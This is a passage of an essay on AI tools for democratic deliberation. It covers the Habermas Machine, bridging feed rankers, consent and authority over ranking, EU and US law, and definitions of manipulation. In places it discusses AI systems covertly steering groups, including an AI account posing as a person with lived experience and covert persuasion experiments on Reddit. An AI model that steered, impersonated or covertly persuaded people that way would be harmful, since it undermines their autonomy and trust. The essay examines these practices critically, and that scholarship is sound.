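The distinction between strategic and communicative uses of language is also less clear than it seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think Habermas failed to prove that strategic uses depend on communicative ones. Critics add that people can act strategically without being selfish. A union negotiator, for example, may badly want a deal and still be sincere in everything they say.

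### Habermas against the Habermas Machine

In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) called consensus in public debate "in any case unattainable" and judged debate by the quality of the contributions, although DeepMind had associated him with the idea that ideal deliberation ends in agreement. "To argue is to contradict," he wrote. In his view, people who care about being right will argue harder, and they learn by correcting each other. He considered agreement necessary only on the basic principles of the constitution, because it gives an outvoted minority a reason to accept the majority's decision for the time being.

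Palomo Hernández argues that DeepMind confused being open to agreement with having agreement as a goal. Deliberation in Habermas's sense requires that openness, since someone who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically, but a good discussion need not end in agreement. If agreement is the goal, the Habermas Machine has failed when a group finds that its differences are irreconcilable, even though that may be what the group needed to find out. Participants in the Habermas Machine also never answer one another.

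Palomo Hernández also says that democratic debate requires both its results and its procedure to stay open to challenge, and that the machine violates both requirements. The charge about results seems overstated, because participants could reject the final statement, nothing depended on it, and DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that several views might persist afterward. Part of the article's criticism of the scoring concerns the utilitarian rule from 2022, which DeepMind had replaced with rankings by 2024.

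The second charge is stronger, because participants could not change the counting rule or the question. The developers' sample questions included whether horoscopes are good for people to read but, as Palomo Hernández points out, not how to regulate big technology companies. This would be easy to fix, as Palomo Hernández partly concedes, because groups could use the same tool on topics they chose. They could also decide after the first round whether they wanted a joint statement or an account of their differences.

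Adding the missing argument between participants would be harder. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, contends that disagreements and emotional reactions are how people discover what others value, and that a tool people regard as neutral may discourage them from examining its statements. DeepMind's control group, whose members read one another's opinions but did not converge, complicates both positions. The machine's statements evidently had an effect that the members' own reasons did not, but the members could not reply to one another, so the group did not test the effect of argument.

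### Mouffe and the power behind a consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe made a more radical objection in "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?" (1999). She argues that every consensus reflects who currently holds power and leaves somebody out, and that describing it as the rational result of discussion hides this. In her view, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries rather than try to end conflict. Adversaries fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so.

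The bridging score in Polis could let a small group block a proposal that most people support. Suppose 90 tenants and 10 landlords vote on two proposals, and the software sorts them into those two groups. A cap on rent increases wins 88 tenants and one landlord. A proposal that landlords should answer repair requests promptly wins 78 tenants and nine landlords. The cap has slightly more support overall, 89 votes to 87, but it scores 0.16 and the repairs proposal scores 0.72. An official reading the list of consensus statements would learn that the town agrees about repairs and might never notice the cap. The landlords have in effect vetoed the cap, which favors people who are content with the status quo, since rents stay uncapped unless someone acts.

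However, the same arithmetic would protect 10 members of a religious minority from 90 neighbors who wanted to close their place of worship. A bridging formula cannot distinguish a vulnerable minority from a privileged one. Someone has to make that judgment, and Mouffe would presumably call it political.

Open conflict can protect existing power too. If tenants and landlords argue over a rent cap for ten years without a decision, rents stay uncapped all that time. Habermas convincingly answers that debate can stay open while parliaments and other institutions make binding decisions in time, usually by majority vote. A majority can act without general agreement, although DeepMind's researchers described agreement as a prerequisite for acting collectively. Agreement matters more when a policy needs the losing side's cooperation.

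Mouffe and Habermas are closer on hostility than their reputations suggest. Habermas, like Mouffe, wanted citizens to treat political adversaries as opponents, not enemies, so feed designers who hope to reduce hostility without reducing conflict can appeal to either. Mouffe's objection applies fully when a designer also rewards agreement on the policy itself.

### Problems that software leaves alone

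Some critics think the whole effort starts from the wrong problem and call it technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical fixes. Software can help make citizens' assemblies faster, cheaper and larger, but their members still have no organization behind them, so a government can ignore what they said. Parties, unions and social movements can campaign, strike or help vote a government out. Palomo Hernández complains that the Habermas Machine leaves such groups out and treats scaling up as a matter of adding more individuals.

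The critics also object to who owns the tools. Palomo Hernández suspects that research like DeepMind's works partly as marketing, since people who see AI helping democracy may demand less regulation of AI. The article offers no evidence that this was a motive, but Google would benefit from the effect whether or not anyone intended it.

These warnings about what a consultation can achieve are fair, but they do not show that the tools and the organizations are rivals. In Taiwan, the statements that both Uber's supporters and its opponents had backed became the agenda for a meeting with the taxi associations. A tenants' union could use consensus drafting to settle its own demands before confronting the landlords. Mouffe would probably not object to this, because the agreement would help the union in that conflict.

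### Who gets heard

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favors people whom others already listen to. Research on American juries had found that men talked more than women and that juries tended to choose high-status men to lead them. Some people are better at sounding reasonable, and listeners discount what some people say because of who they are. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their situation in their own terms without having to look for common ground.

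Equal speaking time is an obvious remedy, and Stanford's online platform allocates it automatically. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, criticizes AI moderators that enforce rigid time limits regardless of context, emotion or how a person communicates. Sanders's argument goes further, because equal time does not ensure that the group takes each speaker equally seriously. A cleaner and a surgeon who each speak for two minutes on hospital hygiene may influence the group very differently.

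AI systems can hide signs of status that a chairperson cannot, because people who know each other only by pseudonyms like Bear and Badger can't hear an accent or see a uniform. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) claim a similar advantage for systems that question each person privately, since nobody can dominate by talking more or speaking better. They also point out how much human-run assemblies exclude: typically only 8 to 13 percent of the people invited accept, members may start to conform to one another over months of meetings, and organizers choose the experts and usually the question.

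That comparison weakens Sanders's objection as an argument against AI in particular. But Revel and Pénigaud go too far when they suggest that the only gatekeepers in such a system would be "seemingly subservient" language models. A model that condenses a thousand answers into a page is a powerful gatekeeper, and it interprets some people's English more accurately than others'.

A system also cannot make up for people who never came. In 2023, the organizers of a European citizens' panel on learning abroad used an image generator to create portraits of imagined beneficiaries. Several showed women of color, who were mostly missing from the panel. Other designers have proposed using AI to simulate absent stakeholders. Chwalisz and colleagues contrast this with the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, where testimony from people affected by the law was among the most consequential moments. Sanders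 would probably have recognized such testimony as what she was asking for.

### Anger, stories and politeness

The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in "Communication and the Other" (1996) that the preferred style of deliberation is calm, general and unemotional. People learn this style in universities and professional jobs, so treating it as the standard of reason puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Young wanted deliberation to make room for rhetoric, storytelling and greeting, which acknowledges the other person.

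Her objection applies to software that rewords messages. Suppose a mother writes to a gun owner, "You people are going to get my son killed." A polite rewording might be "I worry about my son's safety." The new version is easier to answer, but it leaves out her point, which was that someone is responsible. In the chats about gun regulation described earlier, the writer could refuse the rewording. Chwalisz and colleagues discuss a more intrusive design, an "F-bomb translator" that softens harsh language before it reaches the recipient. They accept that this may prevent escalation in volatile online forums, but fear that in a deliberation it would leave people less able to tolerate friction.

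Abuse also silences people, often the same people Young was worried about, so her argument does not justify leaving every message alone. Designers could distinguish abuse from anger, let writers decide on any change, and let readers open the original. They could also reward the kinds of speech she defended. The two feed rankers that used Perspective already raised posts' scores for personal stories, although one also lowered them for moral outrage. Young's criticism is mostly about how such systems treat what people say, so better design could answer much of it.

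### Discovering common ground or deciding with it

Revel and Pénigaud defend AI-generated agreement as long as nobody treats it as a decision. They argue that a group has no single will for a method to find. As with the drafts on the voting age, different counting rules can produce different results from the same opinions, and each result may reasonably represent the group. An AI summary is another such result, so the public should use it for guidance rather than treat it as a fixed endpoint.

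Democratic theorists give several reasons against having AI systems steer groups toward agreement. Everyone can see that an ordinary vote counts each person once, but nobody can see whether an LLM gave each comment equal weight. A model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything but, unlike an official, doesn't have to answer for a bad decision. And if people came to believe the system judged better than they did, they would have no basis for overruling it.

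In practice, it is hard to separate discovering what a group thinks from deciding what to do. Bowling Green's consultation was not binding, yet the county cited its results when it asked for federal money. A summary that officials treat as the public's view can determine what they discuss, even if they can reject every item in it. One safeguard would be to let people add their own options to those the AI drafts, and then decide by an ordinary vote.

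Revel and Pénigaud propose an alternative, the "AI Reflector". It would ask people open questions, challenge them with contrary facts and other people's experiences, and report both shared ground and irreconcilable tensions. Unlike the Habermas Machine, it would not have to predict how each person would rank each draft. Revel and Pénigaud argue that this could represent disagreement better, but admit that it would also make the process harder to inspect. The predicted rankings are the one part of the Habermas Machine that participants could, in principle, check and correct, and the Reflector would not include them.

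### Whether people lose the habit

Chwalisz and colleagues judge tools by how they affect the people who use them. They see an assembly as also a place where citizens practice listening, reasoning and working through conflict, abilities that weaken without exercise. They borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which is whether people keep an ability after the tool is taken away. If the ability declines, the tool was replacing it. People who trained on an abacus, by contrast, can still do arithmetic without one.

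By this test, translation and transcription are close to harmless. A first-draft summary deprives participants of a little practice but may be worthwhile if they revise the draft themselves. At a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which deliberated in seven languages, a facilitator reviewed the summaries that members received in their own language. The objection is stronger when AI makes sense of the whole discussion. One facilitator called grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others said the room lost energy when software took over that task. The paper places the Habermas Machine among the tools that remove the human encounter altogether.

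There is little evidence of lasting damage. The paper cites an experiment in which people did worse at mathematics and reading once ten minutes of AI help had ended, but neither task is deliberation. Few of the tools have been put through Krakauer's test, so the authors mostly have to reason about what would happen. One author, Jorim Theuns, also runs Dembrane, which the paper presents favorably elsewhere and whose software produced the summaries in Esch-sur-Alzette.

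Whether an AI tool gives people more or less practice at deliberating depends largely on what it replaces. Residents lose a chance to practice if a city cancels its assembly and sends them a link to a consensus-drafting website, but they probably gain a little if the website replaces a questionnaire. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to discussions with and without AI help, then observing all of them months later in a discussion without it.

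Some tools try to leave more of the thinking to participants. After hearing an expert, assembly members in Japan have used an app called Cartographer to write down what they think and what they don't yet understand before discussing it with their table. The app's questions and summaries can still shape their answers. Its co-developer Shutaro Aoyama, quoted by Chwalisz and colleagues, warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the system composes a coherent view for someone, who then takes it for their own.

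### Agreeing about what is in dispute

Sharing turns more fairly, leaving messages unsoftened and letting people choose the question would all keep agreement as the goal. A deeper redesign would change what people try to agree about. In "Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals" (2006), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed that deliberation should aim for agreement about the dispute itself rather than how to resolve it. Opponents might accept that each other's values are legitimate, that each other's factual beliefs are credible, or that they are choosing among the same options.

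Agreement on what a question is about can give a vote a clear winner without changing anyone's favorite. Suppose three people are choosing between letting people vote at 16 in all elections (A), letting them vote at 16 in local elections only (B) and no change (C). The first person ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both others. This happens because the third person ranks B, the halfway option, last. If all three come to see the question as how far to extend the vote, the third person's ranking may become C, B, A. Each person still has the same favorite, but B now beats both alternatives.

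An AI system could pursue this goal by drafting an account of the disagreement and asking each side whether it describes their position and reasons fairly. People would be less likely to accept a vague account, because they can tell when their argument is missing. Chwalisz and colleagues favor related designs that warn a group when it has overlooked a perspective or is about to agree without answering a serious objection.

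Mouffe could still object to treating the question as a simple matter of degree. Perhaps the third person ranked B last because letting people vote for the town council but not for parliament seemed to make them second-class citizens. If so, whoever drafted the account would have excluded that objection by framing the question as one of degree. Letting people dispute the description would help, but some framing has to prevail before anyone can vote.

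Young's 2001 article describes an activist who refuses to deliberate with the people responsible for an injustice, because taking part would lend respectability to terms those people had set. An AI system that surfaces dissent cannot include this activist, who objects to taking part at all rather than to how the system summarizes the discussion. The organizers could at least report who declined to take part and why, so that nobody mistakes their absence for agreement.

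## Who may authorize the steering, and what counts as consent

Young's activist objects to terms that someone else has set, and in nearly all the cases described so far, someone other than the participants set the terms.

| Case | Who chose the aim | Who could refuse | What organizers disclosed | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert experiments on Facebook and Reddit | Researchers, and on Facebook the company | Nobody | Nothing beforehand | Nobody beforehand; Reddit moderators complained afterward |
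| Community Notes | X and Meta | Contributors, who opt in; not readers or authors of posts | X: its formula and data. Meta: the basic rule | Contributors can vote notes down; on Meta, authors can request a review |
| Re-ranked feeds | Academic researchers | Participants, by uninstalling; not the people whose posts moved | That feeds would change; in the largest study, not the political purpose | Nobody, short of leaving |
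| Habermas Machine | Google DeepMind | Participants | That an algorithm wrote the statements | Participants could criticize and reject statements |
| AI facilitators | Researchers | Participants, sometimes at the cost of their pay | Usually that an AI would be present | Members could correct it in the chat |
| Public consultations | Mostly officials, sometimes with a vendor | Anyone could stay away, but the result might still affect them | The tools and usually the results | Residents could vote on statements; organizers decided which ones to show |

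The people being steered did not choose the aim as a group in any of these cases. The public consultations came closest, because officials who answer to voters or a legislature backed most of them. The right to refuse protected almost no one except the people who joined. Organizers also disclosed more than they let others change. For example, an outsider can read X's formula and find a flaw in it, but only X can lower the threshold for showing a note.

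### Ends, procedures and the right to govern

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Lecture I* (2024), argues that the companies behind feeds, search engines and chatbots govern their users. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing a community's norms, which a ranking algorithm does for public conversation. Such power needs to serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and belong to someone with the right to hold it. Good results meet only the first requirement. People whose ruler happens to decide well but can't be held to account are still at risk and still subordinate.

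In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar imagines an AI ruler that promotes everyone's interests in communication, shares the benefits fairly and protects people's rights. We would still have to ask what gave it the right to rule. Lazar's example is Meta's Oversight Board. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but in Lazar's view it has no authority to govern, because it exists by Facebook's decision. By the same reasoning, an experiment showing that a ranker reduces polarization without side effects would not show that anyone has the right to impose it.

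Lazar argues that those who control a feed need authority to do so, even though a feed doesn't order anybody to do anything. Lazar's example is an imaginary virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made theft, assault and forbidden messages impossible. It needs no laws or punishments because nobody can disobey, but we can still ask who gave the designers this power.

Designers can also keep their rules secret more easily than lawmakers can. A law generally has to be public to work, since people can't follow a rule they haven't heard of, and people can break a law they know about openly in protest. But a ranking rule works just as well if nobody knows about it. Lazar therefore wants designers to publish their rules in advance and open them to comment, apply them consistently, and build in ways to audit, appeal and resist them, as law tends to do already.

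Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that Lazar starts with the wrong question, which is who may govern. We could first ask what the governed must be able to do to avoid oppression, and demand a justification for every limit on it. This approach also covers harms that no particular ruler causes. If thousands of Community Notes raters each vote sincerely and together keep accurate corrections about some group off the site, nobody has exceeded their authority, but the group still has a complaint.

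Jørgensen also doubts that algorithms differ from law as much as Lazar thinks. Law can remove an option silently by never providing it. American women could not have credit in their own name until 1974, whether or not they knew about a rule or chose to obey it. People can also get around algorithms. Chinese protesters evaded online censors by posting walls of text that repeated the words for "good," "yes" and "correct."

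Lazar's and Jørgensen's approaches work better together than apart. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, where an AI summary folds 200 warnings about the plan's effect on one immigrant neighborhood into a generic category. An elected council might have properly authorized the summary tool, satisfying Lazar's demand for authority, but the neighborhood would still not have been heard. Jørgensen's approach sets a minimum that even a rightful authority must respect, but it doesn't settle who should decide the many questions above that minimum, such as how much weight to give agreement.

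### Owning the platform or choosing to use it

The owner of a small blog can sort its comments in any order, and few people would say the commenters deserve a vote. Lazar accepts that people have domains like this, where they can decide alone. Lazar thinks large platforms no longer qualify, because so many people depend on them for so much of their lives while so few control them. Ownership therefore becomes a weaker justification for steering discussion as a forum grows, though there is no obvious size at which it stops being enough.

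Lazar allows a temporary exception. While good regulation and public alternatives are missing, a company that honestly tries to improve public communication can have authority simply because it is competent and nobody else is available. Community Notes might qualify. But a company relying on the exception should also help bring about the regulation that would end it.

Although users who dislike a platform's ranking can leave, Lazar argues that staying counts as consent only if they have a reasonable alternative, and that a choice between two badly governed platforms authorizes neither. Once most people use the same platform, someone who leaves mainly loses access to everyone else. A platform can also affect people who never joined, for example by spreading false claims before an election, and users cannot consent on their behalf.

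Letting users adjust their own feeds would give them more control, but Ovadya pointed out in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* that few people change such settings. Those most at risk from extreme material often seek it out. A vote among all users has not worked either. Facebook held one on its own rules in 2009, and very few users voted.

Choice works much better as a source of authority in a small group whose members can go elsewhere. If eight members of a book club try an AI facilitator and agree to keep it, they have authorized it about as well as anyone could. Authorization is harder in forums that people cannot easily leave or that affect outsiders.

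### A mandate from government

Lazar calls democratic authorization "the gold standard of authority" but does not want governments to run the feeds. Governments are already the most powerful institutions in most people's lives, and citizens need somewhere to organize against them. When a democracy assumes powers over online speech, it also sets a precedent for authoritarian states. Lazar wants elected governments to set a broad mandate and stay out of daily decisions, roughly as the British government does with the BBC.

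When the European Union regulates a platform, the company often changes its product worldwide to save money, so people in Kenya or Brazil live under rules made by a legislature they cannot vote for. Lazar concludes that a company doesn't gain full authority over its users just by complying with the regulations of some of their governments.

A public mandate suits local consultations much better. Warren County's residents elected the official who approved theirs, and they can vote that official out. The weak point is oversight after approval. Weinberg argues that public bodies usually lack the staff to evaluate AI tools. They write loose specifications, which vendors interpret liberally, and they routinely waive their right to audit the algorithm or audit it poorly. International monitoring norms exist for election technology, but Weinberg finds no comparable standard for AI in deliberation.

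According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, almost nobody has studied which algorithms participation platforms should use, so even a well-staffed city would have little research to consult. An elected official can therefore authorize a tool without being able to say how it will affect the results.

### An assembly of the people affected

Ovadya proposes that platforms instead use citizens' assemblies, as Ireland did on abortion and South Korea did on nuclear power. In Ovadya's example, Facebook wants to decide which political ads to allow in the United States. It pays a fixed sum to an independent organization, which invites all American users, and perhaps non-users who are affected, to enter a lottery. About 100 people, chosen to match the population, spend several weekends hearing from experts and interest groups, discussing the question and voting on proposals.

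The important step is that Facebook commits beforehand to adopting every recommendation that wins, say, more than 70 percent of the vote, or to explaining in detail why it has not adopted any that wins more than 50 percent. A company that has only promised to listen can ignore the result without consequence.

Meta has held forums that resemble this in most respects except the commitment. Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced them as "a new method for making decisions." By March 2026 Meta described the results more modestly, as insights that "inform the development of our products and policies." It lists five forums:

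- climate misinformation (2022), with 257 people in five countries
- bullying in the metaverse (2022)
- generative AI (2023), with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States
- generative AI again (2024), with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa
- AI agents (2025), with 503 people in India and the United States

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design the forums and publishes the results, which gives the forums some independence. Meta also says the metaverse forum led it to add automatic speech detection to the tools for people who build public virtual worlds. But Meta picks the topics, and its page mentions no promise to adopt any recommendation. None of the guiding questions it lists is about what its feeds should reward. Lazar warns of "participation theater," in which a company advertises its democratic intentions but keeps control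 of the agenda and the implementation. The forums seem more useful than that, since a company can learn a lot from 1,545 informed people, but they do not transfer any authority.

Even in Ovadya's stronger version, assembly members don't get people's permission by resembling them, though Ovadya argues that people will accept an assembly because they can identify with such members. Nobody can vote a bad assembly out, either. Holding assemblies regularly would help, because a later one could reverse an earlier one. *Platform Democracy Now!* (Gowder, 2023) proposes a more permanent system, with several layers of councils that would make rules and judge disputes across platforms.

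### If no ranking is neutral

Defenders of bridging reply that a designer who favors agreement shouldn't need special authorization. Every feed has to put something first, and no electorate approved the engagement and chronological rankings that Ovadya criticizes.

Lazar's essay for the Knight Institute points out that it is hard to say what an unamplified post would be. Even a village noticeboard amplifies whatever people pin to it, compared with having no noticeboard. A critic of bridging therefore has to explain why the existing feed is better, not just point out that bridging steers people. A company that leaves an engagement ranking in place has also made a choice it should answer for.

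The lack of a neutral setting does not entitle designers to decide alone how an AI system steers a group. Electoral districts must have boundaries, and no map is neutral between the parties, so people care who draws the map and by what procedure rather than leaving it to the governor alone. Lazar likewise argues that because designers have no neutral setting to fall back on, more of their decisions need justifying.

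Non-neutral rules can also differ in how much judgment they require. Chronological order has a bias, but anyone can predict it, and a post's subject doesn't affect its rank. A bridging rule requires someone to decide which divides matter, how to measure approval and how much to give up for it. Those choices could lower the rank of a tenants' demand or an article about abortion.

Ovadya proposes making bridging the default now and asking the affected population what ranking should reward, and does not claim that designers can do without permission. This seems reasonable as long as the population is actually asked. A default can easily stay in place without the promised review, especially if a company likes the results, so setting a review date in advance would be sensible.

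### When one member's consent changes the discussion for everyone

In the chats about gun regulation, only one person had the assistant, but the other read the reworded messages. If four members of a committee rely on an AI summary and the fifth refuses to read it, the fifth still has to argue with people whose understanding of the discussion came from the summary.

Lazar argues that once enough other people have agreed to something, a person's refusal affects only whether that person gets the benefits. Consenting at that point shows only that the person would rather be included than left out.

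Requiring everyone to agree would protect a member who objects, but it becomes unworkable as groups grow. Suppose each person has a 95 percent chance of accepting an AI facilitator, independently of the others. A group of five would agree unanimously 77 percent of the time, and a group of 30 only 21 percent of the time. A unanimity rule also favors the existing arrangement, which the other members may never have agreed to either.

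A majority vote avoids this in a body such as a town council, whose members accept being outvoted. Where nobody can speak for the group, organizers can still ask less of the dissenter. They could show the tool's output, such as a summary, only to members who request it, or run a second, AI-free room whose conclusions count equally. The group's permission would not replace each member's own consent to something like political profiling, just as a gatekeeper's permission does not replace a participant's consent in a medical trial.

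### Approval given afterward

Organizers often support their methods with surveys of satisfied participants. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that participants in all four countries at Meta's 2023 forum rated the event 8 out of 10 or higher, and that their opinions changed substantially. Both results may be entirely to the organizers' credit, but participants gave those ratings after going through the process, and some had changed their minds during it.

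This matters more when the aim is agreement. A system that is good at finding wording people will endorse could presumably also persuade them to endorse the system itself. If a facilitator nudges a group toward a compromise and everyone ends up pleased, their approval partly results from the nudge.

Approval that participants give afterward deserves some weight, because they know things about the process that they couldn't have known beforehand, just as someone who has finished a course can judge it better than an applicant can. But it is hard to separate what they learned from how the system influenced them. One test is whether they would have approved just as warmly of a system that had moved them the opposite way. If so, their approval is no evidence that the system moved them in a good direction.

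Researchers could run that test by randomly assigning groups to facilitators with opposite leanings and comparing the ratings. A city with less money could tell participants how the tool affected the discussion, including any measured drift, and ask for their verdict again a month later. It could also show the full record to residents who did not take part and ask whether they would accept the same process for themselves. These checks would give the group a sound basis for deciding whether to use the tool again, but they would not turn later approval into prior consent.

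### Rules for deciding on the rules

A group can't decide for itself how it wants to be steered until it has some way to choose who speaks, what the options are and how to count votes. Whoever supplies those first rules has already steered that decision. Meta's forums, for example, use a platform where an AI moderates groups of eight to ten people as they discuss how AI should behave.

Asking another group to approve the first rules only repeats the problem, since that group needs rules too. Parliaments and clubs have faced this as well, and they manage by starting with simple, provisional rules. A group might take turns, let anyone add an option, and decide by majority. These rules also steer the deliberation, but everyone understands them and the group can replace them later.

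A group should not use an AI facilitator in the meeting that decides whether to have one. Similarly, the company whose ranking is under discussion should not write the question, choose the experts or pick the members. Ovadya addresses part of this problem by proposing that an independent organization run the process, and suggests that a body like the Oversight Board could identify the issues.

Lazar suggests that if people can resist a rule without losing much and do not, their acceptance gives it some authority, even if nobody authorized it at the start. This approach is more practical than tracing authority back to a perfect beginning. It makes the right to reopen a decision especially important when the first decision used borrowed rules.

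### An experiment on losers' consent

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI tool could help people accept decisions that went against them. They recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favoring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

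About half of the participants had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Independently of that, about half saw a chart before learning each result. It placed interviewees by how strongly an LLM predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers had to open three profiles, one from each part of the range, and could hear people describe relevant experiences in their own recorded voices. Viewers who had been interviewed could also see their own position and dispute it. Participants who weren't shown the chart went straight from voting to the result.

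The visualization raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this was not significant at the 5 percent level. Support for the policies did not measurably change. People apparently came to accept losing without changing their views, as losers' consent requires.

However, the 0.71 gain in trust applies to people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the same statistical model implies a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their stories felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. If so, the tool raised trust least among the people who had contributed most. The comparison also favored the tool, because participants without the visualization saw little more than a majority result, a kind of explanation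 that one participant said was "not a reason."

The design also shows why a rise in perceived legitimacy does not establish legitimacy. The researchers had arranged in advance for the result to go against each participant, whichever way they voted. Software then chose a set of profiles whose average predicted support matched that result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it.

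Trust rose anyway. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real until they heard their own recordings, which convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The recordings were genuine, but they did not show that the percentages had been counted honestly.

Rigging the results was a reasonable way to study losing, and an ethics board approved the study. A city that rigged its results would be committing fraud, yet a good visualization might make its residents trust it more. The charity facilitators likewise received more praise than any measured gain in equal participation justified. To find out whether trust depends on the quality of a process, researchers would need to show people honest and rigged versions and see whether they trust the honest one more.

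Parts of the tool would still add to the legitimacy of a real vote whose count anyone could check. Losers could hear and assess their opponents' reasons, and the button for disputing a prediction would give people some control over how the system represents them.

### Ranking under EU and US law

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires all but the smallest platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user.

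These very large platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services, including how they rank content, could harm "civic discourse and electoral processes," and must take reasonable measures against the risks they find. The act lists changing recommender systems as one possible measure. It also requires independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

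Lazar sees the act as broadly consistent with a public mandate. The mandate is thin because the act does not specify what ranking should reward or require anyone to consult users. A platform could adopt bridging to reduce risks to civic discourse, but it should then also have to assess whether bridging creates a new risk by pushing controversial topics out of sight. Most live AI facilitators and closed research chats fall outside these duties, which apply to services that spread content to the public. The EU's ban on manipulative AI is in a separate law, the AI Act.

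American law protects the platform's own choices much more strongly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms could moderate and arrange posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on the laws. But the majority said that when a company selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content standards, as Facebook does in its main feed, the First Amendment protects the result as the company's expression. A state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of viewpoints.

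A law ordering platforms to use bridging would therefore face serious constitutional objections. The majority did not decide the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards. A bridging rule based on ratings could be hard to classify, since users supply the ratings but the company decides to reward agreement among opponents.

*Moody* protects companies from the government but does not settle what they owe their users. Lazar's *Lecture II* (2024) rejects the idea that someone who governs other people's relations can treat the governing principles as "mere acts of self-expression." A company might have a constitutional right to choose its ranking and still lack the authority Lazar has in mind. The First Amendment also restricts public bodies that steer. A county that screens residents' statements in its own consultation generally may not reject them for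 their viewpoint, although X could do so on its own site.

For American platforms, this leaves Ovadya's assembly as one of the few democratic routes that do not require the government to regulate speech. A company is free to choose how it ranks content, so it can bind itself to an assembly's recommendations, but under *Moody* a legislature would struggle to make it do so.

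## How to tell facilitation from manipulation

An AI facilitator could manipulate residents during a discussion even if the city council has the right to use it and the residents have agreed to it. Whether it manipulates them depends on how it influences them. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and their definitions give different answers for real AI systems.

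Five acts from the experiments described earlier can serve as test cases:

- A feed ranker moves a hostile political post far down the page.
- A chat assistant proposes a politer version of someone's message.
- A facilitator's summary repeats the number that one member suggested.
- A facilitator argues for a position it does not hold, to stop a group from agreeing too early.
- An AI account poses as a person who has lived through the thing under discussion.

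### Influence that people don't know about

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. Its example is a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them. Other friends, who know that the person worries about gaining weight, quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person has a change of mind without knowing that these friends were behind it. That is manipulation even if the articles are accurate and the person is better off sober.

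Nobody knows everything that influences them, so the definition needs a limit. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people can correctly guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would turn to drink. By this standard, group members would not have to understand the psychology of an AI facilitator's summaries, but they would have to be right about what its designers want it to achieve.

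The philosopher Moti Gorin gave the most difficult counterexample. An employee is competing for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. The employee openly tries to make the rival relapse by drinking in front of them, offering them drinks and praising drunkenness, and eventually the rival does relapse. Most people would call this manipulation, even though the rival knew what the employee was doing. Susser and colleagues reply that if the temptation was irresistible, the employee coerced the rival, and if it was resistible, the rival acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent but strained, because the employee never threatened anyone.

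Klenk (2021) adds in *(Online) manipulation* that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim's luck. Under this definition, if a car buyer happens to see through a salesperson's trick, no manipulation has taken place, even though the salesperson did the same thing as when the trick works. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, whether or not they succeed in a particular case.

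### Influence that gets around reason

A more traditional idea is that manipulators bypass or subvert people's ability to reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes this as the dominant view and argues that it is false. Taken literally, bypassing reason covers little besides brainwashing. In one of Gorin's examples, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. This works only because the voters use reason to infer that the politician is like them. Subverting reason covers more cases, such as a doctor who steers a patient away from a treatment by saying that 10 percent of patients do not survive it instead of saying that 90 percent do.

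But a manipulator can also rely entirely on good arguments, without impairing the other person's reasoning. In another of Gorin's cases, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques firmly believes that life would not be worth living without God. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping he will kill himself. After a period of reflection, Jacques does.

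The view also counts too much as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic warnings about texting while driving, or dressing up for an interview, can influence people without giving them much new information. Few would call either manipulative.

### Influence meant to lead people astray

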